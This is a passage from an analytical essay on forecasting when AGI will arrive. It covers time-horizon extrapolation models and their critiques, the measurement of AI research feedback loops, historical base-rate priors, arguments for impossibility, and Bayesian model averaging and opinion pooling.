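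Co-author Eli Lifland says in AXRP's *50* (2026), an interview on an AI safety podcast, that the scenario's date was close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. The date therefore didn't come simply from these runs. By publication Kokotajlo's median had moved later, though the team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years.

In the first variant, the assumption with the most influence concerned the shape of the curve. Some runs used ordinary exponential growth. In others, each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the last. If the first takes D months, then n doublings take

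D × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9)

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ approaches zero and the total approaches 10 × D, which gives the earlier limit of 40 months when the first doubling takes four months. Reaching any threshold, however high, takes no longer than this limit.

In June 2025 titotal published a long critique of the model. It argued that the accelerating curve strongly affected the predicted dates but had little support in the data. It also argued that a model using this curve barely responds to how capable AI is today. The table shows this second problem for a horizon of one work-year and a first doubling that takes four months.

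| Horizon today | Each doubling 10% shorter | Steady doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 22 months | 30 months |
| 43 seconds | 34 months | 69 months |
| 0.04 seconds | 38 months | 109 months |

Assuming that today's AI is a million times worse delays the accelerating forecast by only 16 months. The choice of curve therefore affects the forecast more than measurements of current AI do. titotal also objected to the model's rule for how much research speeds up as AI improves, because the rule fitted past progress poorly when run backwards.

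Lifland, replying for the authors, accepted and corrected some of the errors but defended the accelerating curve. He argued that people can work on a project for as long as it takes, so an AI that matched them at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which doubling at a steady rate would never reach. Going from one-year to two-year tasks may also take fewer new skills than going from one-week to two-week tasks.

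Ord's paper supports part of this defence. It compares the time horizon to an engineer's "mean time between failures", which goes to infinity when a machine stops failing. An infinite horizon would mean only that AI had become perfectly reliable at one kind of task, so a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date isn't absurd. But this doesn't show that the doublings are getting shorter, or that each is 10% shorter than the last rather than 2%. At 2%, the infinite series of doublings would take 200 months, nearly 17 years. The data available in 2025 couldn't settle this, as titotal argued, but the authors were right that the data couldn't support steady doubling forever either.

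In July 2025 Lifland moved his own median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, because of the corrections and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. In December the authors added a disclaimer that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement. The errors had come to light because one outside critic chose to read the code. Sarma and colleagues think that influential models of AI should get the same kind of organised, adversarial checking as climate and economic models.

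### The December 2025 revision

The team then replaced both variants with a single model that covers AI development from today's systems to superintelligence. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts full automation of coding three to five years later than the AI 2027 model did. Much of the change comes from assuming that, before AI can fully automate coding, it speeds up research less than the earlier model assumed.

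The model again starts from effective computing power, here the computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. As this grows, the time horizon grows too, until it reaches the level the user has set for an "automated coder". AI also gets better at "research taste", the ability to pick experiments worth running. The predicted date for automated coding depends heavily on how sharply the horizon's growth accelerates, its current doubling time, and the horizon required. The curve that titotal criticised is therefore still among the assumptions that matter most, but users can now change it and see the effect.

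The speed of progress after automated coding depends on a comparison much like the one behind r. Let m be the number of doublings of research taste for each doubling of effective computing power. If m is larger than β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, better taste alone can keep accelerating progress until it reaches physical limits. With Lifland's inputs, 38% of runs meet this condition. Many of the others still reach superintelligence fairly soon, and the median run takes five years to get from automated coding to superintelligence.

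Lifland's own date for automated coding is about a year and a half later than the model's, but his date for AGI is about a year and a half earlier, because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip research and the wider economy. Changing the inputs can't account for these effects, since the equations don't include them.

### Whether the loop already sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and METR researchers, try to measure the loop directly. They ask whether progress would keep accelerating if people stopped adding staff and computing power. Good (1965), the statistician who introduced the idea of an "intelligence explosion", thought that a machine able to design better machines would certainly cause one. In their model it might not, because three quantities have to multiply to more than 1:

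r × (extra research effort per unit of AI capability) × (extra capability per unit of software efficiency) > 1

They set r to 1 because software efficiency and research effort have each grown about threefold a year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where making software about 2.7 times as efficient adds roughly 6.5 points. The loop then sustains itself if each extra point raises research effort by more than 1 / 6.5, or about 15%.

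To estimate the actual figure roughly, they note that Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in early 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded, which is below the threshold. The true figure is probably lower still, because people tend to overestimate such gains and because research needs computing power as well as labour.

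The comparison looks less reassuring when the same formula is used with other published estimates. In the next table, only the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency varies, across the range of figures that Cunningham and colleagues list. The growth of research effort stays at threefold.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
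| 3-fold | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

At the highest estimate of r, 9% is already enough. That estimate may be too high, because research effort has probably grown faster than threefold lately, and faster growth in effort lowers r and raises the threshold again. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to coding by AI rose a hundredfold in six months.

The 9% is also an average over a year or more, while the condition concerns the latest point. Suppose, for illustration, that productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four. The average gain would still be 9% a point, but the recent gain would be 19%, well past the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing. In a note for METR (2026), two of them call the calculation "very loose" and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid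 acceleration.

The speed of AI progress may not show whether AI development has become self-amplifying. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) borrows the reproduction number from epidemiology and uses it to compare the strength of the feedback from AI improvements with the rate at which further progress gets harder. Above 1, the feedback outweighs the added difficulty. An epidemic can pass that point while cases are still few, and AI development could likewise become self-amplifying before anyone sees it accelerate. Progress can also speed up for other reasons while the number is below 1. METR's later finding that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 is therefore compatible with a number above or below 1.

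Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs and develops its successor without people, has not happened and isn't inevitable. Cunningham and colleagues apply a different test. A loop could sustain itself while people still did part of the work, and a fully automated loop could fail to sustain itself if r were low.

### Obstacles outside the equations

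Even a precise value of r wouldn't settle the forecast, because the equation behind it treats AI research as one activity with one main input. The largest omission may be computing power for experiments. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software progress alone can't cause an explosion if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. It might if researchers can learn enough from small experiments. The record so far is consistent with either assumption.

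Cunningham and colleagues give another example. Suppose training a model takes two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only the second. If AI makes that process a thousand times as efficient, the computing power needed for training falls to 50.05% of the original amount, so training becomes just under twice as efficient. An observer would see rapid acceleration during the improvement, but it would have to end before overall efficiency doubled, because the first process would still use as much computing power as before.

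AGI could also be far off even if the acceleration is real. Algorithms are easy to test, so AI might become superb at improving them, and at mathematics and programming, without learning to do work that nobody can score automatically. Most definitions of AGI require the ability to do such work, though the loop can run without it.

Growth also depends on how long each round of development takes. In the smooth equations, doublings can get shorter without limit, but Ord shows that the mathematics changes when development goes in steps, as it does in reality. If a company needs at least three months to train each new model, it completes at most four rounds a year. Each round can bring a larger improvement than the last, so progress can still be faster than exponential, but a finite number of finite improvements can't add up to infinity. The curve can reach infinity on a definite date only if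 rounds shrink towards zero length fast enough. Ord expects them to stop shrinking at some minimum length instead. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up as AI took over the research, settle at a faster exponential rate, and level off later.

A minimum of three months per round would have little effect on whether AGI comes by 2035, because more than thirty rounds could still fit before then. It matters more for the most extreme forecasts, in which years of progress happen in a few weeks.

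Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that progress will look closer to a straight line in hindsight, because each addition of agents and computing power brings more repetition and waste. This amounts to claiming that λ in the equation is low and falls as the number of AI researchers rises. Nobody has tested the equation with anywhere near as many researchers as AI could supply. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could run the equivalent of at least two million expert researchers, whereas leading companies employ thousands of people. They also note that economists have checked such models mainly against growth of a few percent a year.

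Researchers' opinions don't settle whether to expect explosive growth. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 specialists in August and September 2025. Those at universities doubted explosive growth more than those at the leading AI companies did. The company researchers may know more about what the systems can do, or they may have chosen their employers because they already expected rapid progress. The interviews can't distinguish these explanations, because the 25 were volunteers from 182 people invited.

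### Finding the assumption that matters

A simulation can still be useful to people who don't trust its forecast dates. Two forecasters who disagree can each run it with their own inputs, then swap those inputs one at a time to see which ones change the result.

Suppose two forecasters use the time-horizon formula again, both starting from 12 hours. One assumes the first doubling takes four months and each later doubling is 10% shorter, and counts a horizon of one work-year as AGI. The other assumes the first doubling takes six and a half months and each later one is 10% longer, and requires a horizon of a hundred work-years. The first forecaster predicts AGI in under two years, and the second in about fifteen.

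| Assumptions | Time to AGI |
|---|---|
| The first forecaster's | 1.8 years |
| … with the higher threshold | 2.6 years |
| … with the slower initial doubling | 2.9 years |
| … with doublings that get longer | 3.4 years |
| … with doublings that get longer and the higher threshold | 9.4 years |
| The second forecaster's | 15.2 years |

Requiring an AGI to do tasks a hundred times longer delays its forecast arrival by less than a year if the doubling time for task length is shrinking, but by about six years if it is growing. Forecasters should therefore ask which is happening before they argue about how long a task an AGI must be able to do. A few more years of measurements could help answer this, as could the figures that Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies to publish, such as how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour.

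## Priors from history and the probability of never

Extrapolations and simulations both depend on a view of how today's AI leads to AGI. A forecaster who trusts no such view can ignore what AI systems do and ask how long comparably ambitious research goals usually take. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagines someone who has been isolated since 1956, when AI research began, and has heard only how much effort went into the field and that AGI hasn't arrived. He defines AGI as software that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost.

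### Seventy failed years

The simplest method treats each year of AI research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. The mathematician Laplace used this idea to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. His rule of succession adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, then takes the fraction of successes. After 64 years without AGI, the rule gave a 1 in 66 chance for the next year and a 20% chance by 2036.

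Davidson rejects this because Laplace's rule gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year. A forecaster using it in 1956 would have put the chance of AGI within ten years at 91%. The answer also depends on the arbitrary length of a trial. Two-year trials would have made that figure 83%, and one-month trials 99%.

He therefore replaces the 50% with a first-trial probability, f, which he estimates from the history of similar goals. After N failures, the next trial succeeds with probability

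1 / (N + 1/f)

and the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is

m / (N + 1/f − 1 + m)

An f of 1/300 means an even chance of success within the first 299 years. By 2026, 70 years had passed without success, with nine more to go until 2035 and 24 until 2050. The chance of success by 2035 is then 9 / (70 + 300 − 1 + 9), or 2.4%.

| First-trial probability | Next year | By 2035 | By 2050 |
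|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 0.8% | 7.0% | 16.8% |
| 1/300 | 0.3% | 2.4% | 6.1% |
| 1/1000 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 2.2% |

The long failure to build AGI should substantially lower a forecast only if the forecaster expected early success, though people often argue from it that AGI must be far off. If the forecaster gave the first year of research a 1/50 chance of success (f = 1/50), the failures cut the chance of AGI in the next nine years from 15.5% to 7.0%. At f = 1/1000, they cut it only from 0.9% to 0.8%. A forecaster who gives AGI by 2035 less than 1% because of these failures must have thought from the start that it would probably take many centuries.

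### Which goals are comparable

The forecast for 2050 varies almost eightfold with f, so the source of f matters. Davidson thinks the most relevant comparison is with ambitious technologies that an established scientific field was trying to build. He lists 11 that succeeded, after a median of 75 years. Because the list omits failures, he derives both an optimistic f of 1/50 and a conservative one of 1/300.

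Other comparisons suggest different values of f. A notable open conjecture in mathematics has about a 1/170 chance of being resolved each year. If only two technologies in history have transformed work and society as AGI might, f should be below 1/130. Davidson calls all these arguments weak and settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value.

Estimating the probability of AGI from historical frequencies runs into the reference-class problem. AGI is an ambitious technology, a hard intellectual puzzle and a possible upheaval in human work, and the historical frequency is different for each class. Even extensive data on how often mathematical conjectures are resolved can't show whether AGI resembles a conjecture.

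We can check a value of f by applying it to other technologies. A reader of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a forum post announcing the work, noted that the same prior should apply to mind reading, or to medicine that extends life faster than people age. If scientists began ten such projects at once, we should expect about 0.3 of them to succeed in the first decade with f = 1/300, and about 1.7, or one every six years, with f = 1/50. Transformative technologies don't arrive that often, so 1/50 looks too high for the class as a whole. Davidson uses a similar argument to cap f at about 1/100.

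Counting failures from a much earlier start date lowers the forecast only modestly. The count could start in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people already wanted to automate their work, which would add nearly 7,000 failures. Because technology changed slowly for most of that time, Davidson weights each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, and all the years before 1956 then count as only 139 to 220 modern ones. With f = 1/300, including them lowers his chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to about 3%.

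### Counting effort instead of years

Research effort has grown enormously since 1956, so a year of AI research today should perhaps count for more than a year in the 1960s. In one version of the model, a trial is a 1% increase in total researcher-years so far. Davidson sets the probability per trial so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research, gets the same forecast as before. AI has grown faster, with the number of peer-reviewed papers rising by about 11% a year over two decades.

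At 11% growth, each calendar year contains about two and a half times as many trials as a typical year of research. The 70 failed years then count as 174 trials, and the nine years to 2035 as 22. With f = 1/300, the chance of AGI is about 4.5% by 2035 and 11% by 2050, nearly twice what it is when each calendar year counts as one trial. With a more optimistic f of 1/50, the chance by 2035 rises proportionally less, from 7.0% to 9.1%, because faster growth also adds past failures.

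A trial can also be a 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest training run to date. To convert computing into research effort, Davidson uses an OpenAI study, which found that better algorithms had cut the computation needed for an image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years, or about five and a half halvings. Total research effort roughly doubled over the same period, so he counts five doublings of computing as one doubling of research. With f = 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is then 7% if the largest training run by that date costs $100 million and 13% if it costs $100 billion.

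His estimates for 2036, made in 2021, show how much the definition of a trial matters:

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |

He combined these versions, allowed a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. His low and high estimates were 1% and 18% for 2036, and 5% and 35% for 2100.

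Even Davidson's higher spending assumption now looks too low. It implies that the computation used in the largest training run grows about two and a half times a year, while the estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues show it growing four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At the faster rate, the industry would complete all of Davidson's trials for 2020 to 2036 by about 2030, and would already have completed about three-fifths of them without producing AGI. Faster growth therefore fits the remaining trials into less time, but also increases the number that have already failed.

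### What pass or fail leaves out

Davidson also calculated that if 2025 passed without AGI, his central estimate for 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%. Anyone who watched AI during those years probably raised their estimate instead. METR's time horizons grew from minutes to hours between 2023 and early 2026, but the calendar version of the model counts that period as three more failures.

A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Epoch AI's illustrated guide to the method, raised a more basic objection: AGI may come in degrees, so it makes no sense to speak of a clear-cut "first trial" whose probability affects all the later ones. Davidson answers that the trials are only a convenient way to generate a probability distribution over the total effort AGI will require. Anyone who dislikes the idea of trials can judge that distribution directly.

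He also tested a more realistic model in which researchers must complete several steps in order. With ten steps, the chance of success in the early years is far lower than in the simple model. But if both models give the same chance of success in the first century, their yearly chances after about 50 years are within a factor of two of each other. They are this close because neither model includes information about how many steps remain.

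Visible progress is evidence about that, so the multi-step model doesn't answer the objection that pass-or-fail trials ignore such progress. Davidson accepts this limit and offers his result as a starting point that other evidence should change.

The size of the change depends on which dates the progress makes less likely. With f = 1/300, the calendar model puts 83% of its probability after 2100. If AGI were still centuries away, it would be surprising to see machines finishing half a day's programming by 2026. If such progress is 20 times as probable (an invented number) when AGI arrives by 2100 as when it arrives later, the chance of AGI by 2100 rises from 17% to 80%, the chance by 2050 from 6% to 29%, and the chance by 2035 from 2.4% to 11%. The evidence in this example doesn't favor any part of the century over another, so the relative chances of AGI by 2035 and by 2050 come entirely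 from the prior.

### Updating on failure when AGI may be impossible

Davidson's formula implies that AGI will certainly arrive if research continues long enough. To allow for "never", the forecaster gives impossibility some probability at the start and updates it along with everything else. If AGI is possible, the chance of seeing N failures in a row is

S = (1/f − 1) / (1/f − 1 + N)

If AGI is impossible, the failures were certain. A prior of 10% on "impossible" therefore becomes

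0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × S)

If AGI is possible and f = 1/300, the chance of 70 straight failures is 299/369, or 81%, so observing them raises the probability that AGI is impossible only from 10% to 12%. With f = 1/50, the chance of those failures is 41%, and the probability that AGI is impossible rises to 21%. Under Laplace's rule, the chance is 1 in 71, and that probability jumps to 89%. Davidson finds such large jumps implausible and takes them as a strong reason to keep f below 1/20.

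People who expected AGI soonest should therefore move furthest towards "never" as the years pass without it. Including the possibility of "never" lowers near-term probabilities modestly. For f = 1/50, the chance of AGI by 2035 falls from 7.0% to 5.5%.

Most of the probability that AGI doesn't arrive this century comes from cases where it is possible but takes longer. With f = 1/300 and the same 10% prior, the chance of no AGI by 2100 is 85%, and impossibility accounts for 12 of those percentage points. If 2100 passed without AGI, the probability that it is impossible would rise only to 14%.

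The starting 10% is a judgement. Davidson keeps it low because most experts think AGI is feasible in principle and because humans show that general intelligence can exist. He would give a much higher figure for turning lead into gold by alchemy.

### Arguments that AGI is impossible

Belsunces Gonçalves lists five works since 2019 that dispute whether AGI is technically feasible. One is by Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, who later expanded their case into a book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They argue that a machine with general intelligence would have to master human conversation. In their view, conversation comes from a complex system, the human mind in its surroundings, whose behaviour keeps changing with context and never settles into a stable pattern. They say mathematics can't model such systems accurately, and a computer can only run a mathematical model. They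 conclude that no computer will have general intelligence, however much data it learns from.

The philosopher William Rapaport replied in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024) that this shows at most that AGI is beyond current mathematics. He also doubts that AGI would need a perfect model of the mind. Language models have since weakened the example, because they sustain long conversations on almost any subject even though nobody wrote down equations for conversation. Landgrebe and Smith claimed only that machines can't master dialogue in its full generality, so they can answer that these systems still fall short of that. But the claim then rules out much less, since a machine might do most cognitive work without conversing perfectly.

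In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer with ideal tools and unlimited access to examples of human behaviour, who must find a program that behaves in a human-like way somewhat more often than chance. They prove that a fast general method for this task would also solve a problem that computer scientists believe no fast method can solve. If that belief is correct, the resources needed grow explosively as situations become more complex, and no realistic amount of data or computing would be enough.

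In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning Is Intractable* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy objects that the proof assumes, without justification, that the examples can come from almost any distribution, although human behaviour has a particular structure. A repaired proof would have to define "human-like" precisely and account for the kinds of pattern a given learning system finds easily.

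Guerzhoy's objection seems right, because a problem that is intractable in general can be manageable in the cases that occur in practice. Finding the best fold for an arbitrary protein is intractable in standard simplified models, yet real proteins fold quickly, and the program AlphaFold predicts many of their shapes well. The theorem is also about imitating humans, whereas most definitions of AGI require good work, which a machine might do differently from humans, as chess programs do.

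Neither reply proves that AGI is possible. The brain shows that matter can be intelligent, but it doesn't show that engineers can find a way to build an equivalent. The arguments for impossibility are a reason to keep its probability above zero, but anyone who puts it above one half needs a version of them that answers both replies.

### "Not this way" and "not at all"

Yann LeCun doesn't say AGI is impossible, though the press often counts him among the sceptics. In October 2024 he wrote that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade". He argues that making language models larger won't produce it, because predicting text doesn't teach a system how the physical world behaves or how to plan. His paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) instead proposes a machine that learns an internal model of the world and uses it to predict the results of its actions.

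About half of the researchers in the Cybernews poll thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, but very few said it was impossible.

A forecaster who agrees with LeCun should stop using the progress of language models to predict when AGI will arrive, and may fall back on something like the historical prior. She then has to decide which past failures count against the new approach. With f = 1/50 and a count that starts in 1956, AGI has a 7.0% chance of arriving by 2035. If she restarts the count in 2022, when LeCun set out his proposal, the chance is 14.5%. She doesn't learn much from either calculation about whether AGI will ever arrive.

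### Bans and catastrophes

AGI could also be possible but never arrive, because people forbid it or research ends. Davidson's 10% doesn't cover these cases, so they add to the probability of never. Seventy years of failure to build AGI provide almost no evidence about how likely these cases are, since a future ban wouldn't have stopped anyone in 1980.

A ban would prevent AGI forever only if it never lapsed. Suppose there is a 20% chance that governments impose a worldwide ban before AGI arrives, and that any such ban has a 2% chance of lapsing each year. If it began now, it would have a 22% chance of surviving until 2100, which adds about 4.5 percentage points to the probability of "not before 2100". Its chance of surviving 300 years is about 0.2%, so it adds almost nothing to the probability of "never". For a ban to be permanent, its yearly risk of lapsing would have to keep falling towards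 zero, perhaps because a world government or a very stable agreement enforced it.

A ban may become harder to enforce over time. If algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient each year, a project that needs a giant data centre today would, in nine years, need less than a ten-thousandth of the computing power. A ban that also stopped research on algorithms would slow this down, but governments would have to monitor research as well as chips. Campaigners also don't usually ask for a permanent ban. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a prohibition on AI far beyond human ability until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe.

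A catastrophe that killed everyone could permanently end AI research. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median specialist gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance and the median superforecaster gave it 1%. Only part of this risk counts toward the probability that AGI never arrives. The same groups put the chance of extinction caused by AI at 3% and about 0.4%, respectively, and an AI capable of that would probably have counted as AGI first. Subtracting these medians gives a rough estimate of the remaining risk, about 3% for the specialists and well under 1% for the superforecasters. A war or pandemic that destroyed the chip industry but left survivors would more likely delay AGI than prevent it, though the delay could last decades or perhaps centuries.

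## Averaging over rival models

A forecaster can find something convincing in several of these approaches. She may expect AI to speed up its own development, suspect that the benchmark trends will run into bottlenecks, and still take seriously LeCun's view that language models can't reach human level. If she has to give a single probability of AGI by 2035, she can average the models. The standard method is Bayesian model averaging:

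P(event | data) = sum over models of P(event | model, data) × P(model | data)

The first factor is each model's forecast once she has fitted it to the data. The second is the model's weight, the probability that it is the right one. Cotra did something similar in 2020 when she divided her probability among her biological anchors.

### Three models and one number

Suppose the forecaster considers three models. In the first, AI speeds up AI research enough for progress to keep accelerating. In the second, the current trend continues, but bottlenecks such as chips, experiments and messy real-world tasks hold it back. In the third, AGI needs an idea that nobody has had yet.

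| Model | AGI by 2035 | AGI by 2050 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | 85% | 97% | 1% |
| Steady trend with bottlenecks | 30% | 65% | 10% |
| Missing idea | 4% | 15% | 50% |

With equal weights, the chance of AGI by 2035 is (85 + 30 + 4) / 3, or about 40%. Other weights give very different answers:

| Weights (feedback, trend, missing idea) | AGI by 2035 | AGI by 2050 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
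| Equal | 40% | 59% | 20% |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 60% | 79% | 9% |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 20% | 38% | 33% |

The 40% depends on how the forecaster divides her belief among the three models, none of which gives that figure itself. If she publishes only the 40%, readers can't work out the weights she used. Weights of 0.2, 0.75 and 0.05 also give 40% by 2035, with a 10% chance that AGI never arrives. Weights of 0.4, 0.15 and 0.45 give 40% too, but with a 24% chance that it never arrives.

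The 40% figure alone also doesn't show how far the forecast could move. The forecaster's equal-weights forecast would drop to 17% if she learned that the feedback model was wrong, and rise to 58% if she learned that no idea was missing. Someone who relied on a single model that gave 40% would have no reason to expect either change.

### How evidence changes the weights

To update the weights, the forecaster multiplies each one by the probability that its model gave to what she has observed, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose AI agents complete a month-long software project in 2027, and the three models had given this probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4. Equal weights become 42%, 37% and 21%, and the chance of AGI by 2035 rises from 40% to 48%. (This keeps each model's own forecast fixed. In practice, the observation would also change the inputs within each model.)

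The forecast moves so little because all three models allowed for the event. The event counts against the missing-idea model, but it favours the feedback model over the steady-trend model by a ratio of only 8 to 7. The forecaster would need 18 independent observations like this one before her forecast passed 80%. A single observation to which the models had given probabilities of 50%, 5% and 1% would raise it to 79%. An example might be a series of equally large improvements, each taking half as long as the one before.

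The weights can also depend on how wide a range of input values each model allows, even when that choice barely affects the model's estimates. The probability that a model gives to the data is an average over all the values it allows, so a model with a wide range loses weight even if some of the values fit perfectly. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an input whose estimated value probably lies between −1 and 1. Whether its prior has a spread of 10, 100 or 1,000 makes almost no difference to the estimate, because all three priors are nearly flat over that range. But increasing the spread from 10 to 100 or 1,000 divides the model's weight by roughly 10 or 100.

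The forecaster might widen a range in the feedback model in this way only to be cautious about a number she doesn't know. If the model's weight then fell tenfold relative to the others, the chance of AGI by 2035 would fall from 40% to 20%.

### Two kinds of average

The formula uses the arithmetic mean of the probabilities, which statisticians call linear pooling. The main alternative, a form of geometric pooling, takes the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of AGI by 2035 are 85/15 = 5.67 under the feedback model, 0.43 under the steady trend and 0.042 under the missing idea. Their product is 0.101, and its cube root is 0.466, which corresponds to a probability of 32%.

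*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the arithmetic mean. If one of the models is roughly right and the forecaster doesn't know which, the arithmetic mean follows from the rules of probability. It also keeps related forecasts consistent, which the geometric mean of odds may not do. In the three-model example, the geometric mean gives a 32% chance of AGI by 2035 and a 17% chance of AGI between 2036 and 2050. These add up to 49%, but applying the same method directly to the models' forecasts for AGI by 2050 gives 69%.

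One can repair this by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities for each outcome and rescaling the results to add up to 100%. The chance of AGI by 2035 is then 37% if there are four outcomes (by 2035, 2036 to 2050, later, never), but 32% if there are only two (by 2035 or not). The forecast for 2035 therefore depends on whether anyone also asked about 2050, which is hard to justify.

The geometric mean is also much more sensitive to extreme forecasts. If the missing-idea model gave 0.04% instead of 4%, the arithmetic mean would fall from 40% to 38%, and the geometric mean from 32% to 9%. If any model gave AGI no chance, the geometric mean would be zero, whatever the others gave.

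That sensitivity is sometimes useful. One of the essay's commenters imagines ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say one in 100 million, and the tenth says one in ten. The arithmetic mean is about one in 100, which would make the ticket a bargain. The geometric mean of the odds gives about one in 20 million. Other commenters report that averaging log odds, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds, has consistently beaten averaging probabilities for yes-or-no questions on Metaculus.

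Geometric pooling also has the theoretical advantage that forecasters who agree on the likelihood ratio of new evidence get the same result whether they pool their forecasts before or after updating on it. An arithmetic mean with fixed weights lacks this property. Bayesian model averaging avoids the problem by updating the weights along with the forecasts.

The arithmetic mean suits the three models better, because their assumptions conflict and the 4% simply follows from one of them. The geometric mean is easier to justify when the forecasts come from people who have each considered all the arguments, since an extreme number may then reflect strong evidence.

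In some cases no average works. The essay describes two experts who start at 50% and then each find independent evidence that lowers their estimate to 25%. Together, their evidence should lower the estimate to 10%, which is below both of their estimates. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, likewise choose a method according to whether people's probabilities rest on shared or private information. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025), a survey of the field, concludes that no single method works for every occasion.

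### The model that isn't on the list

The weights in the example add up to 1, so the forecaster has assumed that one of her three models is right. The statisticians José Bernardo and Adrian Smith call this the closed case. In the open case, the true model isn't on the list and nobody can write it down. Between the two is the complete case, in which the modeller has a truer model in mind but can't use it, perhaps because it is too complicated. *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* (2024) notes that statisticians don't fully agree on where to draw the line between complete and open. *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking* (2024) points out that conventional model averaging assumes the closed case, and that the usual software does too.

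When none of the listed models is true, more data can make the forecaster confident in a false one. Yao and colleagues explain that, as data accumulate, Bayesian model averaging puts nearly all the weight on whichever listed model is closest to the truth. Suppose an event happens 60% of the time, and the only two models on the list put it at 50% and 80%. After 100 trials with 60 successes, the data are about 4,700 times as probable under the first model as under the second. If the two started with equal weights, the first now has 99.98% of the weight, and the averaged forecast is almost exactly 50%.

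Yao and colleagues recommend a method called stacking for such cases. It tests each model on data left out when fitting it, then chooses the weights that would have produced the best combined forecasts, regardless of which model is true. In the example, stacking would give two-thirds of the weight to the first model and one-third to the second, and the mixture would correctly forecast 60%.

However, stacking needs many outcomes to score the models against, and AGI arrives at most once. A forecaster could score them on benchmarks or company revenue instead, but a model that predicts those well may not predict AGI well. Yao and colleagues would ideally replace the separate models with one larger model that contains them as special cases. The AI Futures Project's model does this for part of the problem by letting users choose how sharply the growth of time horizons accelerates, but it can't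 include ideas its developers haven't had.

The philosopher Kyle Stanford has argued that this is the normal state of science. In *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, Ruhmkorff summarises Stanford's view as the claim that scientists are unlikely to think of all the plausible alternatives to the theories they accept. Critics reply that a scientific community may think of alternatives that its individual members miss. Ruhmkorff finds two answers to this criticism inadequate, and argues that Stanford hasn't shown that today's theories probably have plausible alternatives that no one has thought of.

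Ruhmkorff's objection may well hold for mature sciences, but AGI forecasting isn't one. Someone who averaged the published models in 2020 couldn't have included one based on METR's time horizons, because METR introduced that measure only in 2025. We have little reason to think the list of models is complete now.

The forecaster can add a fourth entry, "something else", and give it a weight of, say, 20%. The other three then contribute 0.8 × 40%, or 32 percentage points. The total is between 32% and 52%, depending on what she thinks an unknown model would forecast. She can't update this entry's weight in the usual way, because nobody knows how probable this year's observations were under a model nobody has described.

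Economists often use model averaging even though they think all their models are false. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) says the open case, in which the true model is not among the candidates, is the more realistic one for economics. It acknowledges that giving a probability to a model one knows to be wrong seems contradictory, but cites the argument that averaging can still predict better than choosing a single model.

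### When the argument itself may be wrong

Even a model that deserves its place on the list may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation gives the probability of an event only on the condition that the argument behind it is sound. To get the probability of the event itself, a forecaster needs two more numbers:

P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | unsound) × P(unsound)

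Suppose a simulation gives a 90% chance of AGI by 2035. The forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the simulation is sound, and without it she would give AGI by 2035 a 15% chance. Her forecast should be

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5 = 52.5%

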